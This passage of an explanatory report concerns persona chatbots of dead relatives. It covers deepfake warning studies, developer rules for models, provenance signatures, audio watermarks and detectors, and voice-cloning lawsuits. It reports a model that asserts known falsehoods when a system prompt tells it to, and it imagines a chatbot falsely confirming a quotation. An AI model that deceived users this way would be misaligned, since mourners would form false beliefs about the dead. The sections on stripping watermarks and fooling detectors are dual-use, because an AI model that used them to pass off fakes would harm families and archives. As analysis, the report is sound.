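| Real, wrongly flagged as fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the average guilt rating for the fake was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning, compared with −0.29 in the control group. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect ((2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29)). But among warned viewers who said they believed the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment still relied on the confession to find the person guilty.

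One explanation is that Carter is fictional. Participants had to judge him within a story, and some may have treated even a fake video as a clue to the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out. The fictional setting makes the results harder to apply to news, but it may matter less for memorial chatbots, since a mourner who talks to one is also playing along with a story.

When people explained why they thought the video was fake, they mentioned flaws in the picture or sound more often than the warning. In the burger experiment, 80% of those who recognised the fake after a warning cited something in the video, and 20% cited the warning. As these flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely more on labels, and many may not trust them.

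The general warning didn't make people more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for both the fake and the real confession. A memorial service that displays "Some content may be AI-generated" on every page could similarly reduce trust in a family's real recordings, without showing which lines were generated. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether.

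Specific warnings also have to be accurate. Wrongly flagging the real bribery video as fake reduced the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A testimony archive would make a serious mistake if it labeled a survivor's real recording as fake.

### A witness and an accent

Memorial chatbots are more likely to make claims about other people than to confess to crimes. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such claims, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying on a podcast that she had seen a local politician driving the car. Some read beforehand that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was probably false.

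The warning again reduced the effect without removing it. Spearing and colleagues report its strength as partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other tested factors. This was 12.6% in the first experiment and 6% in the second. Warned participants still thought the politician significantly more likely to be guilty than people who had read only the written account.

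In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

In the first experiment, some participants heard the witness speak with a British accent and others with an Indian one. The British listeners found the Indian-accented witness more believable, perhaps because they could hear faults in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. Earlier research on accent bias had led the researchers to expect the opposite. Listeners may also react unexpectedly to a different voice used to mark invented passages, so a service should test the voice on users first.

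Spearing and colleagues suggest that false claims linger because a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, and people may keep using the false claim if they have nothing better to fill it. If they are right, telling Maya that a reply was invented may not be enough. The service should also tell her what the archive does contain, such as the 1974 letter. Spearing and colleagues also cite another study, in which a general warning that AI makes errors did not stop a misleading article from influencing readers, but the warning combined with a later correction did.

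Labels on some false items can lead people to assume that everything without a label is true, which is known as the "implied truth effect". Other studies have found the opposite, with labels lowering trust in true items too. Either way, labelling only some of a chatbot's sentences seems unwise, because the labels will also affect whether users believe the rest.

### Labels on written arguments

Most chatbot replies are text, and the evidence on labelled text is also discouraging. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments on policy questions. The arguments moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them did not significantly change that effect.

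That result is easy to defend, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. "Grandma would have wanted you to forgive him" is different because it persuades only by appealing to the grandmother's wishes. If a label stopped listeners from attributing the wish to her, they should have little reason to act on it. It is uncertain whether labels do this in practice. Clark and Lewandowsky mention a study in which warnings did not change how far people followed a language model's moral advice, and another in which AI labels lowered belief in online content but hardly changed how likely people were to engage with it.

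Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The viewers' negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but a mourner who talks to a chatbot every evening would not have a week away from it for feelings to fade.

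### Edited pictures and false memories

Even if a label works when Maya reads a reply, a year later she may remember the reply but forget that it came from a chatbot. The best-known evidence on AI and false memories comes from the MIT Media Lab and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who studies memory errors.

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 Americans 24 photographs for two minutes. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set of pictures. One group saw the same photographs again. The other groups saw sets in which AI had edited half of the pictures, turned them all into five-second videos, or done both. The edits changed details such as a bride's expression or added a military vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

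On the 12 questions about pictures with edited versions, people who had seen the originals twice reported an average of 2.3 false memories. Those who saw edited stills reported 3.8, and those who saw videos made from the edited stills reported 4.6. People who saw the edited videos were also more confident in their false memories.

The errors occurred even though the researchers had labelled the second set "AI-enhanced image". The label was poor because it gave no hint of what had changed, and participants thought they were going to give feedback on a photo filter. Every group saw a label, so the experiment can't show whether the label reduced errors.

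Applying the study's numbers to chatbots would be a mistake. The study tested photographs of strangers a few minutes after people first saw them, whereas Maya knew her grandmother for years, and a typed reply doesn't replace a picture she has already seen.

But words can plant false memories too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe Loftus's older experiments, in which witnesses' estimates of speed changed when they were asked how fast cars were going when they "smashed" rather than "hit". In another experiment, researchers led a quarter of participants to remember being lost in a shopping centre as children. In a larger replication, the figure was 35%. An experiment closer to a talking chatbot had a social robot give people wrong information before a memory test, and 77% of the false words appeared in their answers.

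In Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, the researcher Gillian Murphy argues that deepfakes are not a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with older kinds of misinformation. Her team showed people deepfake clips of nonexistent film remakes and found that short written descriptions of the remakes misled people about as well. This is reassuring about video but less so about text chatbots, because text alone may be enough to mislead people.

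People also revise their memories of the dead without a chatbot. In Pillay's *‘The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative’*, Loftus recalls that her grandfather often yelled at her grandmother, yet after his death people remembered him as "the most wonderful man in the world." A chatbot could speed this up by supplying new scenes in which he is kind. A long series of such conversations could plausibly change what a family remembers, but testing this would require following mourners for months. In the meantime, a service can keep the labels in its saved transcripts, so that Maya can check whether a remembered line came from her grandmother.

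### What developers tell their models

Most persona chatbots run on another company's language model, so some of that company's rules apply to them. Separate rules cover role-play, impersonation, invented quotations and voices.

**Role-play.** Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave, permits role-play and does not count it as lying. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it a new name and personality, but can't have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, or give users false information that could deceive them. Claude is also meant to avoid white lies. In Anthropic's example, someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness. Claude should not say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that their grief shows how much they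 cared.

A memorial chatbot could follow the same approach. Suppose Maya asks whether her grandmother forgave her for missing a last visit, and the archive has no answer but shows that her grandmother kept every card Maya sent. The chatbot could comfort Maya truthfully by telling her about the cards instead of inventing a reply such as "Of course I did, pet."

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can adjust some behaviour but cannot override the highest-ranked rules, called "root" rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a root-level section added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenagers that rule out immersive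 role-play involving self-harm, sex or violence. These rules would affect a chatbot that imitates a dead person for a grieving teenager, but they concern the user's wellbeing more than the accuracy of the words attributed to the dead person.

Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to characters, displays a reminder in each chat that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. This is accurate for an invented character such as a wizard, but when a character is based on a real person, the reminder also labels any genuine quotations as fiction.

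Usage policies govern what customers may do with a model, regardless of what the model can generate. Anthropic's policy bans passing off Claude's output as a human's. Since 2025 it has also required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session. A persona chatbot could meet that requirement with a single notice, then mix real and invented lines for the rest of the session without marking which are which.

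Character.AI's terms ban impersonating real people, but enforcement can depend on someone noticing a violation. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a chatbot there with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The company removed the chatbot for breaking the impersonation rule. Character.AI's reminder that its characters are fictional did not help him, because he was never deceived by the chatbot and objected to its existence.

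Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the most specific rule on invented quotations. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, and this one instructs the model to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". It also forbids reproducing passages from books and articles. Someone who asks the app for a recent author's views in the author's own words should therefore get a description or paraphrase, not an invented quotation or a long real one.

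This prompt has a narrow scope. It applies to Anthropic's own apps, and a memorial company that uses the underlying model writes its own instructions. Maya's grandmother was also not a public figure, and her letters are not books or articles. Willison (2026) also points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic leaves parts of the working prompt unpublished. According to the output he got from the model, these include its citation guidelines, which would be among the most useful parts for judging how it handles quotations.

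OpenAI's recent changes are more general. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. If Maya asks, "Why did Grandma forgive Dad?" and nothing in the archive suggests that she did, a model that follows the rule should question the premise before offering a reason. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that an October revision reorganised the *Model Spec* around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

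**Voice imitation.** Rules for a text model don't control what another program does with the text. A service could generate a harmless sentence with Claude and have separate software read it in a dead woman's voice. Usage policies cover more of this. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars using a person's likeness, including their voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This makes a clearly labelled clone easier to defend than an unlabelled one, but the policy leaves open who can consent for someone who has died.

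Models also don't always follow the rules companies write for them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts instructing it to assert things it knows to be false. A persona service could easily write such a prompt by telling the model never to break character. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*.

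A service shouldn't rely on the model to label its own sentences. The software around the model can track which words it copied from a letter and which the model generated, and attach the labels itself.

### Is role-play lying?

An actor who confesses to murder on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Claude by distinguishing sincere assertions, which put forward a claim as true, from performative ones, which "both speakers know" are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly exempts the board game Diplomacy from a personal rule of honesty, since its players have agreed that their words may be false.

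This argument holds only while the user is playing along. If Maya sets up a chatbot of her dead grandmother and it calls her "pet", nobody has lied to her. But suppose the chatbot says, "I always said your father was a good man," and Maya stops playing and asks, "Did you really say that, Gran?" She may want to know whether her grandmother ever said this. If the chatbot answers "Of course I did," it is making a false claim in reply to a sincere question.

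In Anthropic's tarot example, Claude can describe what a card means without endorsing tarot, partly because the user can always ask directly whether tarot works. Maya loses that option if the chatbot must stay in character, because even her sincere questions are answered in the character's voice.

A playful question and an earnest one can use the same words, so the chatbot should treat a question as earnest whenever it concerns what the real person said, did or believed. Correcting Maya when she was only playing spoils a moment, but playing along when she was serious may leave her believing something false about her grandmother that nobody alive can correct. Designers could also put a "Did she say this?" button beside each line, so that the software can answer from the archive without interpreting Maya's tone.

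A deeper problem with the comparison to games is that Diplomacy players know any statement might be a lie, so they can discount all of them, whereas a memorial chatbot is attractive because some of its statements are true and come from real letters. Maya has agreed to a performance, but she can't tell from that alone which lines are invented.

Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Maya has consented to the voice and the pet names, but probably not to a mistaken belief about what her grandmother thought of her father.

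The agreement also doesn't bind anyone else. Maya's father never agreed to any role-play, and if she forwards him the line about him, he may be moved by praise that his mother-in-law never gave. Maya's grandmother may not have agreed to the role-play either.

### From a quotation to a guess

A persona chatbot can signal when it moves from recorded to invented speech without dropping the persona altogether. In this invented conversation, Maya asks, "What did you say when your sister left Frank?"

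The chatbot replies as her grandmother, "I wrote to her, pet. Here it is." A box below shows a picture of the letter, its date, and the words copied from it: "I can't say I think it is right. But there is a bed here, and the children can have the back room." The box is labelled "Her words, 1974", and the chatbot's reply above it is labelled "AI-written" because the model composed all of it, including the word "pet".

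Maya then asks, "So would you be angry with Mum?" The archive has no answer, so the chatbot stops speaking as her grandmother and replies, "I'm going to guess now. I found nothing from your grandmother about your parents' divorce. She disapproved when her sister left Frank, but offered her a bed. She might have felt the same about your mum, or she might have changed her mind since 1974." The label changes to "Guess", and a narrator's voice reads the reply if Maya has the sound on.

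An AI can signal invented speech by separating what a person said from what it guessed. For example, when Maya asks, "But did she say Mum could stay with her?", the chatbot answers, "No. She offered a bed to her sister. The part about your mum was my guess."

A minute later Maya types, "Can I talk to Gran again?" The persona returns and replies, "Of course, pet. Have you eaten?" with the label "AI-written." The label is enough explanation here because the reply doesn't attribute any belief to her grandmother.

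The wording, label and voice change together, so Maya is likely to notice at least one of them. The wording also protects people who weren't part of the conversation. If she sends the guess to a cousin, "She might have felt the same about your mum" still reads as a guess, whereas the same idea in character, "Your mum would always have a bed here with me," would look like something her grandmother said.

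### What marking costs

Marking invented speech makes the conversation less absorbing. Maya asked her grandmother a question and got an answer from a narrator, just when the answer mattered most to her. The narrator's guess took 46 words, whereas a persona could have said "I'd be sad, pet, but I'd not be angry" in nine. The change of voice also reminds her that her grandmother is dead, which some people use these services to forget for a while.

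Signaling invented speech would be harder on some mourners than others. A sudden "I'm going to guess now" could end the conversation for someone like the man in Manning and colleagues' study who lost faith over a single greeting. Mourners who preferred the narrator from the beginning would lose little.

Labels also take up users' attention. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds, and they note that people may overlook the subtler warnings used in real life. If a chatbot labels every greeting as prominently as every opinion, its users will probably learn to ignore the labels.

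A service can reduce these drawbacks by matching the signal to the claim. Small talk needs only a faint, permanent "AI-written" label. The chatbot should switch to the third person only before guessing what the real person thought, said or did. Maya could choose a gentler phrase for the switch, such as "I don't know what she'd have said, but...", and a softer voice. She could also hide the labels during small talk, as long as they reappear when she saves or shares the conversation.

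A mourner shouldn't be able to turn off the signal that marks the AI's guesses about her grandmother. Without it, the conversation would be smoother, but she could no longer tell her grandmother's opinions from the model's.

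## Provenance records and watermarks

A label on a screen helps only the people who see that screen. Suppose Maya's cousin receives an audio file of their grandmother with nothing attached. He could try to show that it is an unaltered recording of her, using information someone added to the genuine file, or that software made it, using traces left in the fake. EBU (2025) calls these tasks authentication and detection. If he can't authenticate the file, it may still be genuine, and if he finds no obvious traces, it may still be synthetic.

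### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file, so that anyone can check later whether the file has changed. In a simplified example, a recording consists of the numbers 12, 40 and 31. The program multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3, adds the results to get 185, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 88. If someone changes the 40 to 41, the result is 90. But this method is easy to fool, because 14, 39 and 31 also give 88. With a cryptographic hash, finding a second file that gives the same value is practically impossible. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 256 ones and zeros.

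A forger can still alter a recording and publish a new hash to match. Digital signatures prevent this by using two keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Signing software calculates the signature from the private key and the hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the file has changed or somebody signed with a different key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the public key to a named organisation or device, and a trusted time service can add the date.

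The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for using these tools on media. Its provenance records are called Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each one contains statements about a file, such as when a camera recorded it or which program edited it. Software lists these statements with a hash of the content and signs the list. Version 2.3 of the standard added support for live video, plain text and another audio format.

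### One interview, from camera to excerpt

In this invented example, an oral history archive films the grandmother's sister in 2026, more than fifty years after she left Frank. She says, "My sister thought I was wrong to go. She told me so. But she had the beds made up before I'd packed." The archive later posts a short excerpt.

| Stage | What the signature covers | Whose key |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Details of the camera, the time and a hash of the video | The camera's |
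| Cataloguing | The speaker's name and other notes, with the video unchanged | The archive's |
| Making a smaller copy for the website | A hash of the new file and a link to the original as its "parent" | The archive's software |
| Cutting the excerpt | A hash of the excerpt, a note of the cut and a link to its parent | The editing program's |
| Uploading to a platform that doesn't support C2PA | Nothing, because the platform makes a new file and drops the record | Nobody's |

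The smaller copy needs its own signature because compression changes the hash even when nobody has edited the content. If the editor had combined the interview with music or other footage, the record would list each of these as a component.

A viewer who has only the excerpt can check its hash but not the original's. Under C2PA, she has to rely on the editing program, which checks the original's record when it opens the file and notes the result. An archive can let viewers check the original themselves by publishing the full interview alongside the excerpt.

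When the platform drops the record, the viewer loses the speaker's name, the date, the camera details and the fact that the clip comes from a longer interview. C2PA describes such losses as common on social media. The archive can store a copy of the record in a searchable database and find it again using a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a description of the picture or sound that stays similar after compression. Fingerprints can match the wrong file, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. The watermark is inaudible or invisible and contains an identification number. A genuine recording can contain such a watermark, which indicates only that there is a record to look up.

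The database also helps against someone who removes the archive's record and signs a false one. A search would find two records for the same interview, and the archive's would have the earlier date.

### Valid signatures on misleading clips

Suppose the editor keeps only the first sentence about the sister, "My sister thought I was wrong to go." Every signature is valid and every hash matches, but the grandmother now seems much colder than she was. A careful viewer could notice the link to a longer interview and look for the rest, but most people will see a badge and look no further.

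The sister may also be wrong about the beds. C2PA acknowledges that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". Murray and Sternfeld (2026) take the same view of archives in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Archives can confirm that a source is authentic, but they leave researchers to judge whether its content is true.

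The key in a C2PA signature usually belongs to a device or program, which limits what the signature can establish. If a camera films a deepfake playing on a screen, its signature on the footage will be valid because the camera did record that screen. Someone who steals or misuses a signing key can also produce false records that pass every check. The *Identity Assertion* extension lets a named person or organisation sign specific statements in a record, so viewers know whom to question about them.

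C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust recordings that have no provenance record, and advises against assuming anything from a missing record alone. A missing record shouldn't count against family recordings, because most of them are older than the standard. A family can still create a record for an old file. If Maya's mother signs recording 143 today, the signature will show that nobody has changed the file since then, but it can't show what happened to it before.

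### Testimony archives and libraries

Archives of old testimony have the same problem with dates. The USC Shoah Foundation began filming survivors long before anyone signed video in this way. It works with Starling Lab, a joint project with Stanford University that develops ways to capture, store and verify historical records.

Their first test case, in 2021, was the testimony of Anita Lasker-Wallfisch, who survived Auschwitz as a member of the camp's orchestra. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Starling Lab* describes copies of her testimony on dozens of servers. The lab has since extended the work to the Foundation's wider archive and helps run a 22-petabyte storage system for it at USC, according to Starling Lab's *Distributed Storage*. The system belongs to a network that automatically checks whether each participant still holds an intact copy. If one institution lost a testimony or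 quietly altered it, the others would still have the original.

New interviews can have a provenance record from the start. The USC Shoah Foundation has filmed the survivor Marta Eva Shemesh with equipment that adds the time and location as it records. The Foundation overstates the protection when it says that files preserved this way "cannot be copied or faked", since anyone can copy a video or make a fake of the same survivor. But the Foundation can use the signed original to show that a fake is not its recording.

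Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes a newer project on Christopher Morris's photographs of the 1989 American invasion of Panama. The team calculated a hash for each slide when digitising it. It then signed each statement about a picture separately and linked the picture to other evidence, such as contact sheets, press passes and Morris's spoken account. The links matter because a signed photograph of Panama can still circulate with a caption placing it in another war.

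A sample record from the project gives a creation date of December 22, 1989, and has a signature from November 2024. An entry in a public ledger proves that the record existed in 2024, but the 1989 date depends on Morris, the archivists and the other documents. Starling Lab also claims that separating a picture from its context immediately signals tampering. That is true for someone who checks the picture against the archive, but someone who sees the picture alone on social media gets no signal.

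Other institutions are at an earlier stage. ARCHANGEL, a British trial from 2017 to 2019 that included The National Archives, stored fingerprints of records on a ledger shared between institutions. Murray and Sternfeld report that the ledger's capacity limited the video test to 256 minutes and every partner needed staff to maintain the system. Since January 2025 the Library of Congress has led a group of archives, museums and government bodies studying C2PA. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the questions the group has collected, including how to document the digitisation of audio and how to connect copies to their originals. According to NISO's *Preservation and Trust in Scholarly Communications, Part One*, an audio-visual working group began drafting tiered recommendations in 2026.

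A small archive can calculate a hash for every file now, store the list separately, and check the files against it each year. This costs little and would reveal any later change to the files.

### How audio watermarks work

The cousin's unlabelled file may have no provenance record to recover, so he may have to look for signs that software made it. The easiest sign to interpret is a watermark that the voice software added on purpose.

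An older method shows the principle. Digital speech is a list of numbers, perhaps 16,000 for each second. The software adds 1 to some of them and subtracts 1 from others, following a secret pattern. The detector multiplies each number by +1 or -1 according to the same pattern and adds up the results. In one second of speech, the watermark contributes 16,000 to the total, while the speech itself mostly cancels out. If the speech numbers are typically about 30 in size, they contribute only about 3,800 in either direction (30 × √16,000), so the watermark stands out. In a tenth of a second, the watermark contributes 1,600 against about 1,200 from the speech, so very short clips are much harder to judge.

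Meta's AudioSeal uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One network generates a faint signal suited to the particular speech, and the software adds it to the sound, as *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains. During training, a second network learns to find the signal, even in clips that the researchers have deliberately damaged. It checks the audio moment by moment, so it could pick out a few cloned lines in a documentary that otherwise uses genuine recordings.

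To watermark audio, Google DeepMind's SynthID converts it into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is over time. It adds the watermark to the picture, then converts the picture back into sound. Google says the watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

A missing watermark proves very little, because the clip may come from software that doesn't add one. A detected watermark is much stronger evidence that a clip is synthetic, but it isn't conclusive. Meta has published the code for its AudioSeal watermark, so somebody could add it to a survivor's genuine testimony to make the recording look fake. An archive with a digitally signed original could rebut a false claim of fakery, but a family with an old voicemail probably couldn't.

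### What watermarks survive

Ordinary compression now rarely prevents detectors from finding audio watermarks. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), the detector found AudioSeal's watermark in every clip after MP3 and AAC compression and flagged no unmarked clips.

Neural codecs do far more damage to watermarks. They reduce speech to a compact code, from which a neural network rebuilds sound that a listener hears as nearly the same. An inaudible pattern can easily disappear in the process. Detection of AudioSeal's watermark fell to between 55% and 91% after one such codec, depending on the setting, and to zero after another. DeltaMark, a newer method designed for this problem, did better on the first codec, but its detection rate on the second was only 6.9%.

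A watermark that survives may still be too damaged to read. At the harshest setting of the first codec, the detector found DeltaMark's watermark in 96.5% of clips but recovered the full message from only 56.5%. Detection is enough to show that a clip carries a watermark, but an archive that stores an identification number in the watermark needs the whole number.

*NeuMark* (2026) also found that AudioSeal held up well under ordinary audio processing but poorly under neural codecs. Speed changes caused problems for every method it tested. The toy watermark shows why. If the marked numbers shift position even slightly, the detector multiplies them by the wrong signs and the total falls towards zero. Simple cuts should do less harm, since the remaining audio still carries the signal.

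Re-recording a clip by holding a phone up to a loudspeaker adds echo, background noise and small changes in timing, so a family can't count on a watermark surviving it.

### Detectors for speech without a watermark

When there is no watermark, a detector has to analyze the speech itself. Developers train it on real and synthetic clips to give each new clip a score, and they choose a threshold above which a clip counts as real. Raising the threshold lets through fewer fakes but rejects more genuine speech. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) defines the usual measure, the equal error rate, as the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips rejected equals the share of fakes accepted.

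Detectors' error rates are low on familiar material. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports an equal error rate of 0.82% for one of the best detectors on a standard test, rising to 2.85% on compressed speech. On a set of Chinese recordings, another strong detector had a rate of 13%, and a weaker one had 49%, almost the same as guessing.

Even a low error rate can be too high for an archive. A detector with a 2% error rate would label about 1,100 of the Shoah Foundation's 55,000 genuine testimonies as fake. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detectors are trained on calm speech read aloud. An elderly survivor crying on a tape from the 1990s sounds very different, so the real number could well be higher.

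*AUDETER* (2025) tested existing detectors on a large collection of recent synthetic speech and found that they were notably less accurate on the more recent generators. Accuracy also varied between speakers, so a detector that works on a clone of one relative's voice may fail on another's. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) recommends training detectors on many generators and recording conditions, but developers can only train on generators that already exist.

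Fakes from real life are even harder to detect. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* describes a test on deepfakes that people encountered online in 2024. A common accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by about half compared with earlier tests, a drop that would reduce even a perfect detector to guessing. That collection is already old and contains nothing from the speech generators of 2025.

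Re-recording can defeat detectors too. In *AUDDT* (2025), one detector correctly classified only 8.7% of clips that had been played aloud and re-recorded, far worse than chance. A relative could easily have done this to the cousin's file by playing it on one phone and recording it on another.

Archives and newsrooms can still use a detector to choose which clips to investigate first. They shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether a recording is genuine, especially when the speaker has died and can't vouch for it.

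### Separate records for words and voice

If the cousin's file does contain a watermark, he can correctly conclude that the voice is synthetic, but he still won't know whether his grandmother wrote the words. A service could use the same clone to read her 1974 letter and to speak a line that a language model made up, and both clips would carry the same watermark.

A standard C2PA record might not help much either. Its usual label for AI-generated media describes how software produced the file, so it would apply to both clips. The record can also list material given to the model, such as the letter, but the model's output can still differ from the letter's text.

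The record should therefore describe the words and the voice separately. For the two clips, it might contain the following:

| | Reading of the letter | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "But there is a bed here, and the children can have the back room." | "Your mum would always have a bed here, pet." |
| Source of the words | Letter to her sister, 1974, with a hash of the scan | A language model, with its name and version |
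| Changes to the words | None, but the previous sentence is left out | Not applicable |
| Who vouches for the source | Maya's mother, who keeps the letter | The service |
| Voice | Synthetic, with the software and sample recordings listed | The same |
| Who decided the delivery | The software | The software |
| Her approval | None for this reading | None |

The rows about the voice are identical, and the difference that matters to the family is only in the rows about the words. A third clip, taken from the grandmother's own recording, would have her real voice, and its record would list the question she was answering.

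Most of the necessary tools already exist. C2PA lets organisations add their own kinds of statement to a record. The *manifest reference* for its software lets a statement cover one stretch of time or text, so a clip that mixes a quotation with an invented sentence could have a separate entry for each. With *Identity Assertion*, Maya's mother could sign the entry about the letter without vouching for the voice, which she knows nothing about. Services still need to agree on a set of fields, so that they all describe the words in the same way and a viewer's software can display the descriptions.

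The service should sign both parts and a hash of the audio together. Otherwise, someone could attach the letter's record to the invented reply. Software could also transcribe the clip and compare it with the text in the record.

A platform can strip this record as easily as any other, so the service should also start the audio with a narrator who says, "This is a computer voice reading a letter from 1974," which the cousin can understand without any software.

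## Training data and permission

A provenance record can list the recordings used to make a synthetic voice without showing that anyone agreed to their use. Permission is complicated partly because a voice clone of Maya's grandmother depends on recordings of thousands of strangers as well as her own.

Developers first train a speech model on a large general collection of recordings. Microsoft's researchers trained their 2023 model VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English speech by more than 7,000 speakers, after which it could imitate a new voice from three seconds of audio. The training audio came from LibriVox, whose volunteers read old books aloud and give up their rights to the recordings. A one-minute sample of the grandmother is only one part in 3.6 million by comparison, but it determines whom the output sounds like. A persona chatbot likewise combines a language model trained on a huge body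 of text with one person's letters or messages.

People in the two layers have different reasons to object. A LibriVox reader may never hear herself in the output but may dislike helping to build a product that competes with paid narrators. She agreed to any use of her recording, but someone who recorded a chapter of Jane Austen in 2008 is unlikely to have had voice cloning in mind. The grandmother might instead object to being imitated.

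### One recording, five permissions

Maya's grandmother recorded her 200 answers so that her family could play them. Other uses of the same files go well beyond that.

| Use | What it produces | Can the family undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the answers to relatives | Nothing new | Yes |
| Publishing them online | Copies that strangers can keep | Only in part |
| Training speech recognition | Better transcripts | Only if the developer retrains the model |
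| Training a general voice model | Speech in other people's voices | Only if the developer retrains the model |
| Cloning her voice | New sentences in her voice | They can delete the clone, but not audio that others have saved |

An archive can take down an interview it published by mistake, but deleting the file after a model has trained on it doesn't change the model. It therefore makes sense to ask permission for training before it begins, and separately from permission to publish.

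### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, did ask beforehand how their recordings would be used. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) describes their allegations against Lovo, a company that sold synthetic voices. ("ROP" is the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity.) According to the allegations, Lovo hired them through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that his recordings would be used only for a research project, and an employee gave it. Sage was told that hers were test scripts for radio adverts, for internal use. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

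The actors later heard a podcast narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They then found Lovo marketing clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice. Most of their copyright claims failed. Copyright in a sound recording only protects against copying the recorded sounds themselves, and a voice clone makes new sounds. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in a pitch to investors.

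The claim about training failed because the complaint didn't explain what training is or how it works, so the judge couldn't tell which right Lovo had infringed. He allowed the actors to try again. The BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reported that the training claims would go ahead, but at that point they had failed as written.

The actors amended their complaint three weeks later, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo then told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a business, on May 27, 2026. The judge paused the case the next day, before a hearing due on June 16, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.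 The pause leaves the training question undecided. Lovo put its assets at about $245,000, so even a victory might bring the actors little money. If the cloned voices count as assets, someone may try to sell them.

Other suits could settle the question first. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies want the cases dismissed (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)). The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes suits accusing nine companies of collecting users' recordings without consent. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss former NPR host David Greene's claim over a voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026)).

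A synthetic voice can resemble a broadcaster even if the developer never used her recordings. A model can also be trained on a narrator's recordings without sounding like her, and she would probably need the developer's own files to prove that the training took place.

### What voice companies ask for

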